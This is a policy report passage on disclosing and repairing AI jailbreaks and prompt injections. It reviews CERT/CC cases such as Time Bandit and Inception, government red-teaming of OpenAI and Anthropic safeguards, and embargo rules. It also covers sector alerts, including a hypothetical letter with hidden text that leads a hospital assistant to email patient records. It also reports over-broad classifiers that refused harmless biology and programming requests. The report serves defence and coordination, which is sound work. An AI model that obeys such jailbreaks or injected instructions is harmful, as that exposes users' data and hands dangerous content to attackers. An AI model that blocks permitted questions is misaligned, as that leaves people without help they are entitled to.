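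Labels would work well for a model built into many products, as long as the companies using it know which model it is. They would help little with a jailbreak that transfers to other models. If someone reported a jailbreak on Claude, subscribers who followed only "Llama 3.3" would not receive it until an analyst had tested it on Llama and added that label. The center would also have to vet its subscribers, since a feed of working jailbreaks would be very useful to attackers.

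### CERT/CC's first jailbreak case

CERT/CC had handled a simpler jailbreak a few months before the two that affected many services. Its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes Time Bandit, a jailbreak that could get ChatGPT to give instructions for making weapons or drugs. Dave Kuszmar, who found Time Bandit, later also reported Inception.

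CERT/CC notified OpenAI on December 16, 2024, and published its findings 45 days later, on January 30, 2025. Its analysts reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row. They saw ChatGPT remove the prompt for violating its usage policies and then answer it anyway, so a safeguard had apparently flagged the prompt but not blocked the answer. CERT/CC said OpenAI had mitigated the problem by the time of publication. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked CERT/CC for disclosing the findings and said the company was working to make its models more robust against jailbreaks.

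So a CERT can take a jailbreak through the ordinary process when one company is responsible for it. In the note's entry for OpenAI, CERT/CC reports that it has received no statement from the vendor, although the text above the entry quotes the company's spokesperson. A blank entry in one of these notes is therefore not good evidence that a company stayed silent. OpenAI may have sent its comment by some route that didn't update the entry.

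### Two jailbreaks and eight services

CERT/CC published note VU#667211, on the two wider jailbreaks, on April 25, 2025. Kuszmar had reported the first and Jacob Liddle the second. The jailbreaks could make models produce content about controlled substances, weapons, phishing emails and malware. CERT/CC considered each one low in severity on its own, but thought the risk was higher because they worked on so many services.

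The note lists seven companies:

| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Statement recorded | Status for Inception | Status for the second jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Yes, dated March 27 | Not affected | Unknown |
| Anthropic | March 6 | 50 | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google | March 6 | 50 | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral AI | March 6 | 50 | No | Unknown | Unknown |
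| OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| X | April 8 | 17 | No | Unknown | Unknown |

CERT/CC notified seven competing developers in five weeks, an achievement few finders could have matched alone. There is no sign in the dates that it needed new legal powers or a new institution to do this.

The list nevertheless grew slowly. CERT/CC notified Meta 12 days after the first five companies, and X, listed as the vendor of Grok, 33 days after them. CERT/CC's normal 45 days run from the first report, so a company that it identifies late has less time to respond. X had about a third as long as OpenAI to deal with the same jailbreaks. CERT/CC gives no reason for the delay. It may have learned only gradually which services the jailbreaks affected, or had trouble finding the right contact.

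The text names Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks, but Microsoft has no entry among the vendors, and there is no public record that it received a notice. CERT/CC may have contacted the company some other way, or expected OpenAI to deal with the problem because Copilot relied on OpenAI's models. Relying on OpenAI would have been risky, since Microsoft puts its own instructions and filters around those models.

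DeepSeek took three weeks to reply. The evidence it received apparently included what looked like the model's internal parameters and system prompt, the hidden instructions a deployer gives a model before a conversation starts. DeepSeek said the model had made these up, so no information had leaked. It considered the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protections.

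DeepSeek did not deny in this statement that Inception worked. Yet its entry for Inception reads "Not Affected", while the text of the same note lists DeepSeek as affected. DeepSeek probably meant that it doesn't count jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, but the form had no way to record that position while also acknowledging that the jailbreak worked. A reader would expect the field to report a test result, but it seems to reflect a dispute about definitions instead.

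The version of the note that CERT/CC publishes for other organizations' software to read is more misleading. Its format allows only two statuses, affected and not affected, so it omits the six companies marked "Unknown". The file lists only DeepSeek as not affected by Inception, and it lists no vendors for the second jailbreak. A security program that read only those fields would report that no known product was affected. The file also has no CVE identifier for either jailbreak, only a CERT/CC case number that both share.

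There is also little public information about repairs. According to the note's text, various affected vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the entries contain only DeepSeek's statement. Given what happened with OpenAI's comment on Time Bandit, this doesn't show that the other six ignored CERT/CC, and some of them probably made changes. But a reader can't tell which companies acted, when they acted, or whether they blocked both jailbreaks or only the wording in the report.

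CERT/CC described its own tests of Time Bandit, but the later note describes no tests before the notices went out and no retest afterward. It also omits the number of attempts, so an outsider could not compare the success rate after a repair with the original rate. A Gemini or Claude user who read the note in April 2025 would have learned that a jailbreak had existed and that some developer had probably fixed it, but not which one.

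### Comparison with a fault in AI software

In the jailbreak case, CERT/CC reached seven companies, and at least some of them changed their services before publication. The case of SGLang, the program for running language models, looks like a failure by comparison. CERT/CC had only one project to contact and still got no cooperation or patch.

An organization that ran SGLang still got more use out of the warning. It could check whether it had the program, look up six CVE identifiers, and keep the server off untrusted networks until a fix appeared. Someone who used one of the eight chatbots could do none of this. Repairs probably went better in the jailbreak case, but the SGLang case left a much better public record.

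Both results may have depended more on who was responsible for the fault than on its type. The jailbreaks affected hosted services belonging to large companies, which could change them centrally and had reputations to protect. An open-source project may have very few people to answer email. Time Bandit, which involved one large company and one hosted product, went more smoothly than either. Three cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the number of companies involved and their willingness to answer matter at least as much as whether the fault is in code or in learned behavior.

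### What CERT/CC has learned and what it plans

Before these reports arrived, CERT/CC staff had already struggled to decide whom to notify about flaws in classifiers trained by gradient descent. Jonathan Spring, who worked there, and his coauthors considered that type of flaw in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*. They saw no clear line of communication between the researchers who knew about flaws in learning algorithms and the organizations that ran systems built on those algorithms, and they thought CVE identifiers might help create one. The two groups are closer now, at least for chatbots, because people who find jailbreaks test the same products that the public uses. Companies that build those chatbots into other products still have little contact with the people who find the flaws.

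In the summer of 2023, researchers at CERT/CC's parent institute decided that AI urgently needed its own response team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024). The team, AISIRT, was meant to develop ways to respond to incidents in AI systems and to coordinate the people involved. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, the institute's director, Paul Nielsen, said the institute's research had reinforced the need for an AI coordination center.

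CERT/CC then described its early experience in *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*, published in August 2024. Longpre and colleagues cite it as an extension of ordinary disclosure practice to AI, where they say many cases still have no precedent. They also point to Vultron, a formal CERT/CC protocol that describes a disclosure involving several vendors as a series of states. Such a model suits the 2025 jailbreaks because each company was at a different stage. On April 8, DeepSeek had already replied, while X was just receiving its notice.

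CERT/CC also acknowledges, on its page about common challenges, that expectations about disclosure vary widely in the AI community and that it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability means there. No protocol will remove this disagreement. DeepSeek, for example, agreed in its reply to keep improving its model but did not commit to closing this particular jailbreak.

In 2026 the institute connected FLARE-AI to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to communicate with vendors about a case. McIlvenny said in Carnegie Mellon University's article that CERT/CC could now examine a reported flaw across platforms. It could then issue CVE identifiers and public notes to inform vendors, integrators and users. Experts from CERT/CC and AISIRT will review incoming reports and arrange disclosure where they think it is warranted.

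Examining several platforms is the right change because it addresses how slowly the list grew in 2025. If analysts had tried both jailbreaks on a fixed group of leading services before sending the first notice, Meta and X could have been notified on March 6 with everyone else. The promise of CVE identifiers is harder to rely on while people still dispute whether jailbreaks qualify.

CERT/CC could improve its notes without anyone else's agreement. For each company, it could publish the date of the notice, whether the company had acknowledged it, how many times the jailbreak worked in CERT/CC's own tests, and the result of a retest. It could put the company's opinion on whether the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability in a separate field. Readers would then have known whether Inception worked on DeepSeek's chatbot, even with DeepSeek's statement unchanged. Developers can also warn one another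 directly, which may be faster, but someone would still have to tell the companies outside that group.

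## Fixing the weakness and publishing it

In July 2025, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. It found two vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections blocked anyone from exploiting them. CAISI then combined the vulnerabilities with a prompt injection, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

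That is fast, but it is weak evidence of how long a model weakness takes to fix. The attack needed both ordinary software faults and a model that followed an attacker's instructions, so OpenAI could stop it by fixing the faults alone. OpenAI did not explain what it changed, and the agent may have been just as easy to mislead afterward.

### Repairs after government testing

Britain's AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its testers met OpenAI's staff about once a week and sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or gave its classifiers extra training. Some of the weaknesses were configuration mistakes that let harmful material enter or leave without triggering a check, and retraining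 the model would not have fixed those.

*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Anthropic gave both government bodies early versions of its classifiers to test. The testers got past them with prompt injections and disguised requests. Anthropic patched the vulnerabilities behind the injections and improved its detection of disguised requests. In response to one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack rather than just that jailbreak.

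These accounts come from the companies, and neither gives a jailbreak's success rate before and after the repair. The government statements are short. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says CAISI's research led to concrete security improvements. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the institute's testers benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. A CERT would need similar access to help with repairs at this level.

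### The repairs open to a developer

Updating a safety classifier is usually the quickest fix, because the developer doesn't have to change the model itself. Anthropic trained and released a new classifier for the Amazon jailbreak of Fable 5 in less than three weeks.

A crude classifier is easier to make than a precise one. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its classifier sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic did this as a precaution, not in response to a jailbreak, but a developer rushing to fix one could do the same. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published 59 days after the model's launch, reports that the new version cut these switches to a weaker model by about 85% in tests.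 It still blocked questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gained much less than patients did.

Classifiers can be more precise than that. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic system that refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours, and none got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Other classifiers miss a fair amount. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's monitoring caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology material and 80.6% of the high-risk hacking material in a deliberately difficult test.

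Retraining changes the model's own refusals, which helps when a deployer runs the model without the developer's classifiers. It takes longer and can change behavior unrelated to the report. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain, although about one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals. The improvement also came in a new model, almost two months after GPT-5.6, so it didn't help deployers that stayed on the old one.

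Restricting an agent's tools or permissions can limit the damage even if the model remains easy to fool. GPT-5.6 asks the user to confirm certain high-risk actions, and OpenAI keeps the confirmation rules in the model's instructions so that it can change them quickly. Deployers can add their own rules. Confirmation works well against prompt injection, because a user who sees a request to forward private documents to a stranger can refuse it. It doesn't stop a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker and will confirm the action. To guard against jailbreaks, a developer can instead limit who has access to the dangerous ability. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced hacking skills only to a small group of testers at first, and to other defenders later.

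Developers can also ban accounts. OpenAI had switched off its bans for the AI Security Institute, so the institute's testers could keep going after their attempts were flagged. By the end of the testing, developing a new universal jailbreak took so many flagged attempts that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned first. Bans are much less useful against someone who copies a finished jailbreak from social media, because somebody else made the flagged attempts. They can also affect a finder acting in good faith, whose activity may look exactly like an attacker's. As a milder measure, OpenAI can make Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

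Withdrawing a hosted model stops every jailbreak of it at once, but also takes it away from everyone who was using it properly. Anthropic objected to the recall of Fable 5, which it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the objection seems right for a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new. If a jailbreak gave reliable help with a biological weapon, losing the model for a few days would be worth it, though a developer could often avoid withdrawing the model by blocking the subject until it had a better fix.

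### Whether jailbreaks can be fixed quickly

Google thinks jailbreaks need long-term work, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of them.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) provides good evidence that fixes can be quick. The researchers gave several defenses one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote about 1,000 imitations of each kind, aimed at different forbidden requests. The researchers used these imitations, along with harmless questions, to train one of the defenses, a classifier that screens what users type. Averaged over three models, the classifier reduced the success rate of the same kinds of attack by 99.6%, and of variants it had not seen by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless questions rose only slightly.

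Much of the classifier's protection came from the imitations. When the researchers trained it on the original examples alone, about 12% of all the test attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they used the full set. Another defense, which searched for fixed patterns in the text, stopped most attacks of the kinds it had seen but did noticeably worse on the variants. Rewording a jailbreak can easily remove the pattern while keeping whatever made the jailbreak work, so a developer that blocks only the reported prompt has probably not fixed much.

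The experiment was easier for defenders than real life would be, because the test attacks came from fixed sets. A determined attacker would study the new classifier and try to get around it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method might find ways to exploit it. They also assume that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak afterward, and they warn against relying on quick repairs alone where a single answer could do substantial harm.

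Experience with recent models is less encouraging. After the AI Security Institute found its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The institute then found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its release. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the ones it received, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones, according to the security company Penligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A company facing hundreds of working jailbreaks will make little progress by blocking them one at a time.

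Models become harder to break over time. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the later of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of request. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

A company that receives a jailbreak report only has to block that method and its close variants, and developers have done this in weeks. Google is right that making a model resist jailbreaks nobody has reported yet is slow, but that is a weak reason to turn reports away, particularly since they supply examples to train on.

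### How a repaired weakness returns

A correction to a line of code normally stays in the next version, but a new AI model has different weights, so its developer has to train and test the refusals again. On OpenAI's most severe biology requests, GPT-5.5 gave a safe response 95.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94.3%, before any classifiers were applied. OpenAI called this a slight regression. In exchange, the newer model wrongly refused about 1% of harmless biology questions, down from about 8%. Most users would probably welcome that trade, but a coordinator who had closed a biology case on GPT-5.5 could not assume that GPT-5.6 Sol was safe too.

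Some classifiers have the same problem. OpenAI added classifiers to GPT-5.6 that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause an answer that looks dangerous. Patterns of activity differ between models, so OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each one and cannot simply copy a repair from one model to another.

The usual precaution is regression testing, which means rerunning old attacks against each new version. OpenAI did this with Astra for the jailbreaks from its earlier rounds of testing. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a related method for a safety filter in a commercial product. In each round, the developers retrained the filter from its original starting point on all the old and new data they had kept. Its score on one type of misinformation rose from about 22 to 99 out of 100 within two versions, and the early gains lasted through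 the sixth version.

A coordinator could also keep a test set and ask for a retest whenever a developer replaced a model named in an old case. It would have to keep the test set secure, because some of the jailbreaks in it might work again.

### Open weights after a report

Most of these repairs depend on the developer running the model. If the developer has released the weights, people hold copies on their own machines, and the developer cannot put a new classifier in front of those copies, ban anyone from using them or switch them off. It can take the file off its download page and release a better version, but nobody has to install it, and people can go on sharing the old one.

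A developer can also offer a patch as a small trained add-on to the model. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), three known jailbreak methods worked every time on two open models, Gemma-9B and Mistral-7B. Adding a written safety instruction made no difference, but a trained add-on for each model cut all three success rates to zero. The results don't show how the patch would do against a new method. Still, it would give a CERT a familiar kind of fix to recommend. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model could install the patch or put a separate classifier in front of the model.

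Someone who runs their own copy of a model to get dangerous answers would leave the patch out. They can also train the refusals away, so they may not need a jailbreak. Keeping the attack method secret therefore does little to stop them. Secrecy does more to protect products built on copies of the model, such as a public chatbot whose users can only type questions, or an email assistant that an outsider could reach with a prompt injection. The coordinator should focus on the deployers of these products, because they have a reason to install the patch.

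### How long the embargo should last

CERT/CC's 45 days are at the short end of the usual range, which its *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives as 45 to 90 days. The document also advises both sides to treat any stated period as the start of a negotiation. Some open-source developers work much faster. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026) gives 14 days as the longest embargo that certain security mailing lists accept.

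For a hosted model, 45 days looks like enough for a first repair. OpenAI needed one business day to fix the ChatGPT Agent flaws, and Anthropic needed less than three weeks for the Fable 5 classifier. Making Fable 5's biology classifier more precise took between 45 and 90 days. Allowing 90 days also makes sense for open-weight models, since deployers need time to install what the developer releases.

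An embargo only helps while attackers don't know the method, so its length should also depend on how hard the weakness was to find. Jeremy Stanley, an open-source developer, was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover a bug found with AI, which would make secrecy pointless. Dahlman, another open-source developer, replied that it mattered whether the finder had used a small model on a home computer or tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. He also doubted that dropping embargoes would get anything fixed sooner. Jailbreaks also vary in how hard they are to find. The AI Security Institute needed six hours for its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and another expert team might well have needed no more. Three months of secrecy would protect users much less in that case than if the method had taken months of specialist work.

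Deciding when to end an embargo is harder when no repair exists. CERT/CC publishes software vulnerabilities anyway, which puts pressure on the vendor and lets users protect themselves, as SGLang's users could. People who read about an unrepaired chatbot jailbreak can rarely protect themselves, and the possible victims of a weapon built with its help cannot. Publishing the prompt would mainly help people who want to misuse it.

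If secrecy were permanent, governments and customers would never learn that a developer had left a serious weakness open. The best compromise is to reveal at the deadline that the weakness exists and whose models it affects, but to keep the method secret. That is enough to put pressure on the developer. CERT/CC has long withheld some details. When it introduced the 45-day rule in 2000, it said it would continue to withhold exploits, the programs or code that show how to use a vulnerability, as Government Technology reported.

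CERT/CC's reasons for moving its deadline mostly apply to jailbreaks too. A coordinator should publish sooner if attackers are already using the jailbreak or somebody has posted it. Restructuring a model's safeguards could justify an extension, much as changing a technical standard does. But a developer could claim that almost any jailbreak requires restructuring, so an extension should require a temporary measure, such as a broader classifier, and a new deadline.

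### What to publish, and when

The coordinator can release the details in steps:

| Information | While developers work on a repair | If the deadline passes without one | After a repair passes a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the weakness exists | Confidential | Public | Public |
| Affected models | Confidential | Public, with versions | Public, with the date of each repair |
| Type of technique | Confidential | Broad type only, such as jailbreak or prompt injection | Enough to explain which safeguard failed |
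| Success rate | Confidential | A rough range | Exact figures before and after, with the number of tries |
| Full method | Developers and the coordinator's testers | Developers and the coordinator's testers | Vetted researchers, and the public only once it fails on every affected model |

A weakness can be disclosed to deployers as well as developers and still be kept confidential. Deployers who could protect themselves, for instance by removing an agent's access to email, should get a private warning before the weakness is made public.

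The hardest decision is whether to publish the type of technique. Other developers need to know it to check their own models, and outside researchers need it to tell whether a repair fixes the cause. But if a jailbreak took months to find, one informative sentence might save an attacker most of that time by narrowing the search, so the coordinator should keep the public description vague until the repair has held up against variants. If the method has already spread widely on social media, a vague description only hinders defenders.

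If the jailbreak works on four companies' models and only three have repaired theirs, the full method should stay private. The coordinator can still name the three and say when each made its repair, which puts fair pressure on the fourth. If a model's weights are open, the method may have to stay private indefinitely, because some old copies will never be repaired. The harmful answers should stay private in every case.

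Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want their proposed clearinghouse to publish the number and severity of the jailbreaks it receives, and how long each model's developer takes to fix them. Customers could then avoid slow developers without seeing the prompts.

### What a deployer needs from the notice

A company that has built an AI model into a product may not know whether a repair has reached the product, so it needs a longer notice than SimpleHelp's customers, who needed little more than a version number.

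The notice should name the affected models, versions and access routes, since a cloud provider may run the same model with different classifiers. It should include a case number that other warnings can cite. It should also explain what an attacker could achieve, because a jailbreak that produces malware matters less to a clothing store than a prompt injection that exposes its customers' messages. Most importantly, it should state plainly whether the developer has already fixed the problem for everyone or deployers need to act. Any instructions to deployers should be as specific as "install this version" or "turn off the agent's ability to send email until this date."

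The deployer also needs to know how to look for past attacks. A developer can often describe signs to search for in the logs, such as a burst of blocked requests followed by an unusually long answer, without revealing the attack prompt.

Finally, the notice should mention any side effects of the fix. Anthropic's new Fable 5 classifier blocked more harmless programming requests, and a software company that didn't know this might have spent days looking for a fault in its own product.

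## Warning the organizations that use the models

Health-ISAC, the information sharing center for the health sector, sorts software alerts for hospitals much as WaterISAC does for water utilities. It could also sort notices about AI models, if they included something a hospital could act on.

### What an alert contains

Health-ISAC's ordinary alerts are much like those about SimpleHelp. In October 2025, its *Daily Cyber Headlines* (2025) reported a fault in mMedica, a program that stores patient data, and told members to look for versions before 11.9.5 and upgrade them.

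A longer alert also explains why a vulnerability matters to the sector. Health-ISAC's *Critical Ivanti Xtraction Vulnerability* (2026) points out that Xtraction often gathers data from clinical systems. Attackers needed a login to exploit the vulnerability, but the alert warns that password theft is so common in healthcare that they probably already had one.

Each alert carries a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label, which tells recipients with whom they may share it. They may share a TLP:CLEAR (formerly TLP:WHITE) alert with anyone. They may share a TLP:AMBER alert only within their own organization and with clients who need it to protect themselves. A TLP:RED alert is for the named recipients only.

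ISACs also send indicators, which are data that reveal an attack, such as the internet address of an attacker's server or the hash of a malicious file (a short code calculated from the file's contents). Many ISACs send indicators in STIX, a standard format that security software can read. A hospital's firewall can then block an attacker's address within minutes, without anyone there reading the alert.

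Attackers can get around indicators by renting a new server or changing one byte of the file. Indicators are still worth sharing because attackers often reuse a server or file against many victims, and an exact match rarely blocks anything harmless. A jailbreak is even easier to change, since anyone can reword it. The bigger problem is that the hospital never sees the prompt, because the attacker types it into the developer's service from another computer. The hospital's firewall couldn't block the prompt even with a complete list of jailbreaks.

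A prompt injection does pass through the hospital's own systems, usually in an email or a document. The hospital could filter for the reported wording, but would miss a reworded version. A classifier that recognizes similar wording would catch more attacks, but would also flag some harmless messages. If a hospital receives 50,000 emails a day and its classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will get about 50 false alarms a day. If one real attack arrives every week, that is about 350 false alarms for each attack.

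Other parts of the same attack may produce ordinary indicators, such as the account that sent the email or the web address that received the stolen data. Blocking these will stop the attack until the attacker changes them.

Indicators also work for some poisoned models, because a model's weights are stored as a file. In research for a case study on poisoning, Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed container registries (online stores of packaged software). About 70% of them let outsiders change the contents, and 1,453 AI models were at risk. If an attacker replaced one of those models, an ISAC could circulate the hash of the altered file. Members could use the hash to find and delete the file, but it wouldn't match a copy that someone had since retrained or compressed.

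### A prompt injection against a hospital's assistant

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant that reads referral letters, looks up patient records and replies by email. Health-ISAC learns that hidden text in a letter can make the assistant send records to an attacker. The vendor has not fixed the flaw yet.

The hospital can protect itself that afternoon. It can stop the assistant from sending email outside the hospital, or have staff approve every message. It can limit the assistant to the record of the patient named in the letter. It can also search outgoing mail for records that have already been sent.

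General advice of this kind already exists. The Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026) recommends giving AI tools access only to what they need and requiring human approval before they run code or make high-impact changes. Some products have a setting that limits such access. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode limits many of the tools that connect ChatGPT to the web or to outside services. This makes data theft by prompt injection less likely, but users lose some useful features.

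An alert could therefore tell members to turn off external email in a named product until the vendor confirms a fix. That instruction is about as short as "upgrade to 11.9.5", but it is worse for members because the weakness remains and staff lose a feature they may depend on. Health-ISAC would also have to send a second alert when it was safe to turn the feature back on, or some members would do so too early and others might never do it.

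The alert also has to arrive while customers can still act on it. *Copilot AI Bug Could Leak Sensitive Data via Email Prompts* (Dissent, 2025) reports that Microsoft had patched EchoLeak, the prompt injection against Copilot, before the public heard of it, and knew of no attacks. By then customers had nothing to switch off. Health-ISAC had faced the same situation with a coding error in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for building AI assistants. Microsoft advised that users did not need to do anything, but Health-ISAC still sent *Critical Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2024) to raise awareness of the growing use of AI in healthcare.

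An ISAC could instead warn members privately during the embargo, with an alert marked TLP:AMBER. One of the many recipients may well leak the alert, so it should name the feature to turn off but not explain how the attack works.

Some members will not know that the alert applies to them. Many healthcare organizations have incomplete or outdated vendor lists, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), and vendors leave AI-specific risks unreported. A hospital may not know that a vendor added an AI assistant to its scheduling software after the hospital bought it. Health-ISAC's own July 2026 report on AI vendors urged healthcare organizations to look beyond conventional security reviews when they check a vendor, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Health-ISAC Report Warns Healthcare Leaders to Strengthen AI Supply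 Chain Oversight*.

### A jailbreak that helps outsiders write malware

Now suppose Health-ISAC hears of a jailbreak that makes a popular model write malware. Only the developer can block it. Even if the hospital's assistant runs on that model, changing its settings or switching it off wouldn't stop the attackers, because they have their own accounts.

Health-ISAC could tell members to install patches promptly and keep good backups, but they should already be doing that. If alerts only repeat standing advice, people learn to skip them. Pam Lindemoen of RH-ISAC, the center for retail and hospitality, warned at a conference in March 2026 that members would lose trust in their ISACs if the quality of the information fell (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). She was talking about automated alerts, but members would lose trust over vague ones too.

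Health-ISAC would do better to wait until the jailbreak produces something members can look for. Malware written with it has a hash and probably contacts a server, and a program attacked with it has a name and perhaps a patch. Health-ISAC can then send an ordinary alert, and it hardly matters to the hospital whether a person or a model wrote the code.

One exception is a jailbreak that lets attackers turn a newly published patch into a working attack within hours. A hospital that normally takes two weeks to install patches would need to know about it. FS-ISAC's *2025 Year in Review* describes the early warnings from FS-ISAC, the financial sector's center, as tactical, operational and strategic. A faster patching schedule is a strategic matter, better suited to a briefing for managers than to the daily list of things to block.

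A jailbreak also concerns the hospital if it works on the hospital's own public chatbot. If someone can get the chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose, the answer appears under the hospital's name. The hospital can restrict the subjects the chatbot discusses, add a filter, or take the chatbot offline.

A useful rule for an ISAC is to send a warning only if members could do something differently after reading it:

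| Problem | What a member can do | Should a sector ISAC send it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error in AI software | Install the fix or isolate the server | Yes |
| Tampered model file | Search for the hash and remove the file | Yes |
| Prompt injection against a product that members use | Cut permissions or turn off a feature | Yes, if it can name the product and the setting |
| Jailbreak of members' public chatbots | Add a filter, restrict subjects or close the chatbot | Yes, to members that run one |
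| Jailbreak that helps outsiders write malware | Nothing in the model | Only once there is malware or a target to name |
| Jailbreak that helps outsiders make weapons | Nothing in the model | No, it should go to developers and governments |

### What the ISACs do about AI now

ISACs deal with AI as a tool for their own staff, a tool for attackers, and something attackers can exploit. The last gets the least attention.

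At the March conference, Denise Anderson, who runs Health-ISAC, said the center was looking into whether AI could speed up its alerts and the collection of public information for its daily reports. Lindemoen was more skeptical and saw nothing on the market that people trusted. John Denning, the security chief of FS-ISAC, said his center concentrated on advice that members could act on. Anderson also chairs the National Council of ISACs, which was considering a cross-sector working group on AI. The group would exchange advice on using AI responsibly, so it would not necessarily handle reports of model weaknesses.

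The ISACs pay much more attention to attackers who use AI than to attacks on AI itself. Health-ISAC predicted in January that AI-enabled attacks would be a top concern of the year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Enabled Attacks Will be a Top Concern for 2026* (2026). In August, Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2026) covered the US government's plans to revise its National Vulnerability Database in response to AI, amid warnings of a surge in newly discovered faults. IT-ISAC, the technology companies' center, has dedicated forums for AI-related threats and regards AI as one of many tools that attackers use, alongside phishing and custom malware. That approach makes sense for AI-written malware, but it leaves out attacks that target an AI model.

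For weaknesses in AI systems themselves, the ISACs mostly publish guidance. Health-ISAC shared seven papers from FS-ISAC, the financial sector's center, in *FS-ISAC Artificial Intelligence White Paper Series* (2025). One covers attacks on AI systems and the controls against them, and another helps companies assess generative AI vendors. Health-ISAC also has its own AI working group. The Center for Internet Security, which published the prompt injection report, also houses MS-ISAC. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that advises on policy, announced playbooks for AI-related incidents in *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025).

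A guide to prompt injection helps a hospital set up an assistant safely, but the hospital cannot learn from it that a product it has already installed has a vulnerability. The public alerts from these centers include some about coding errors in AI products, such as the one in Copilot Studio. The centers may have privately warned members about particular model weaknesses, since much of what an ISAC distributes never becomes public.

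### CISA's playbook

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. The FBI, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and companies including Google, IBM and Microsoft helped develop it, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases the JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook and Fact Sheet* (2025). The playbook explains how a company can report an incident or vulnerability in an AI system to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry, and what CISA will do with the report. Sharing is voluntary. CISA can add information from other sources, remove details that identify the victim and send the result to ISACs and foreign governments.

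The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident by damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The attack on the hospital's assistant would qualify. A jailbreak that produces malware would be hard to fit under this definition, as it is under the CVE definition, because nobody has broken into the AI system.

CISA rehearsed the process with companies in two exercises in 2024 before it published the playbook. It has apparently not published how many real reports it has received since. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June executive order had created, and WaterISAC told its members about the launch in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026).

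### Incident sharing through MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, which administers the CVE Program, also maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of the ways attackers target AI systems. In October 2024 it added a private exchange for incident reports (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can submit a report of an attack or accident, and MITRE then considers the sender's organization for a trusted group that receives anonymized reports from others. FS-ISAC, the hospital company HCA Healthcare and several banks worked on the project. The reports build on STIX, according to *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), so members' software should be able to read them.

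An ATLAS entry suits a model weakness better than a list of indicators does, because it can describe a technique, such as hiding instructions in a document, together with the defenses against it, and the description still holds after the attacker changes the wording. It is less useful for an urgent warning. A hospital needs to know which product to restrict today, and the anonymization that persuades a victim to report may remove that detail. The reporting form is also the longest of those that Longpre and colleagues compared.

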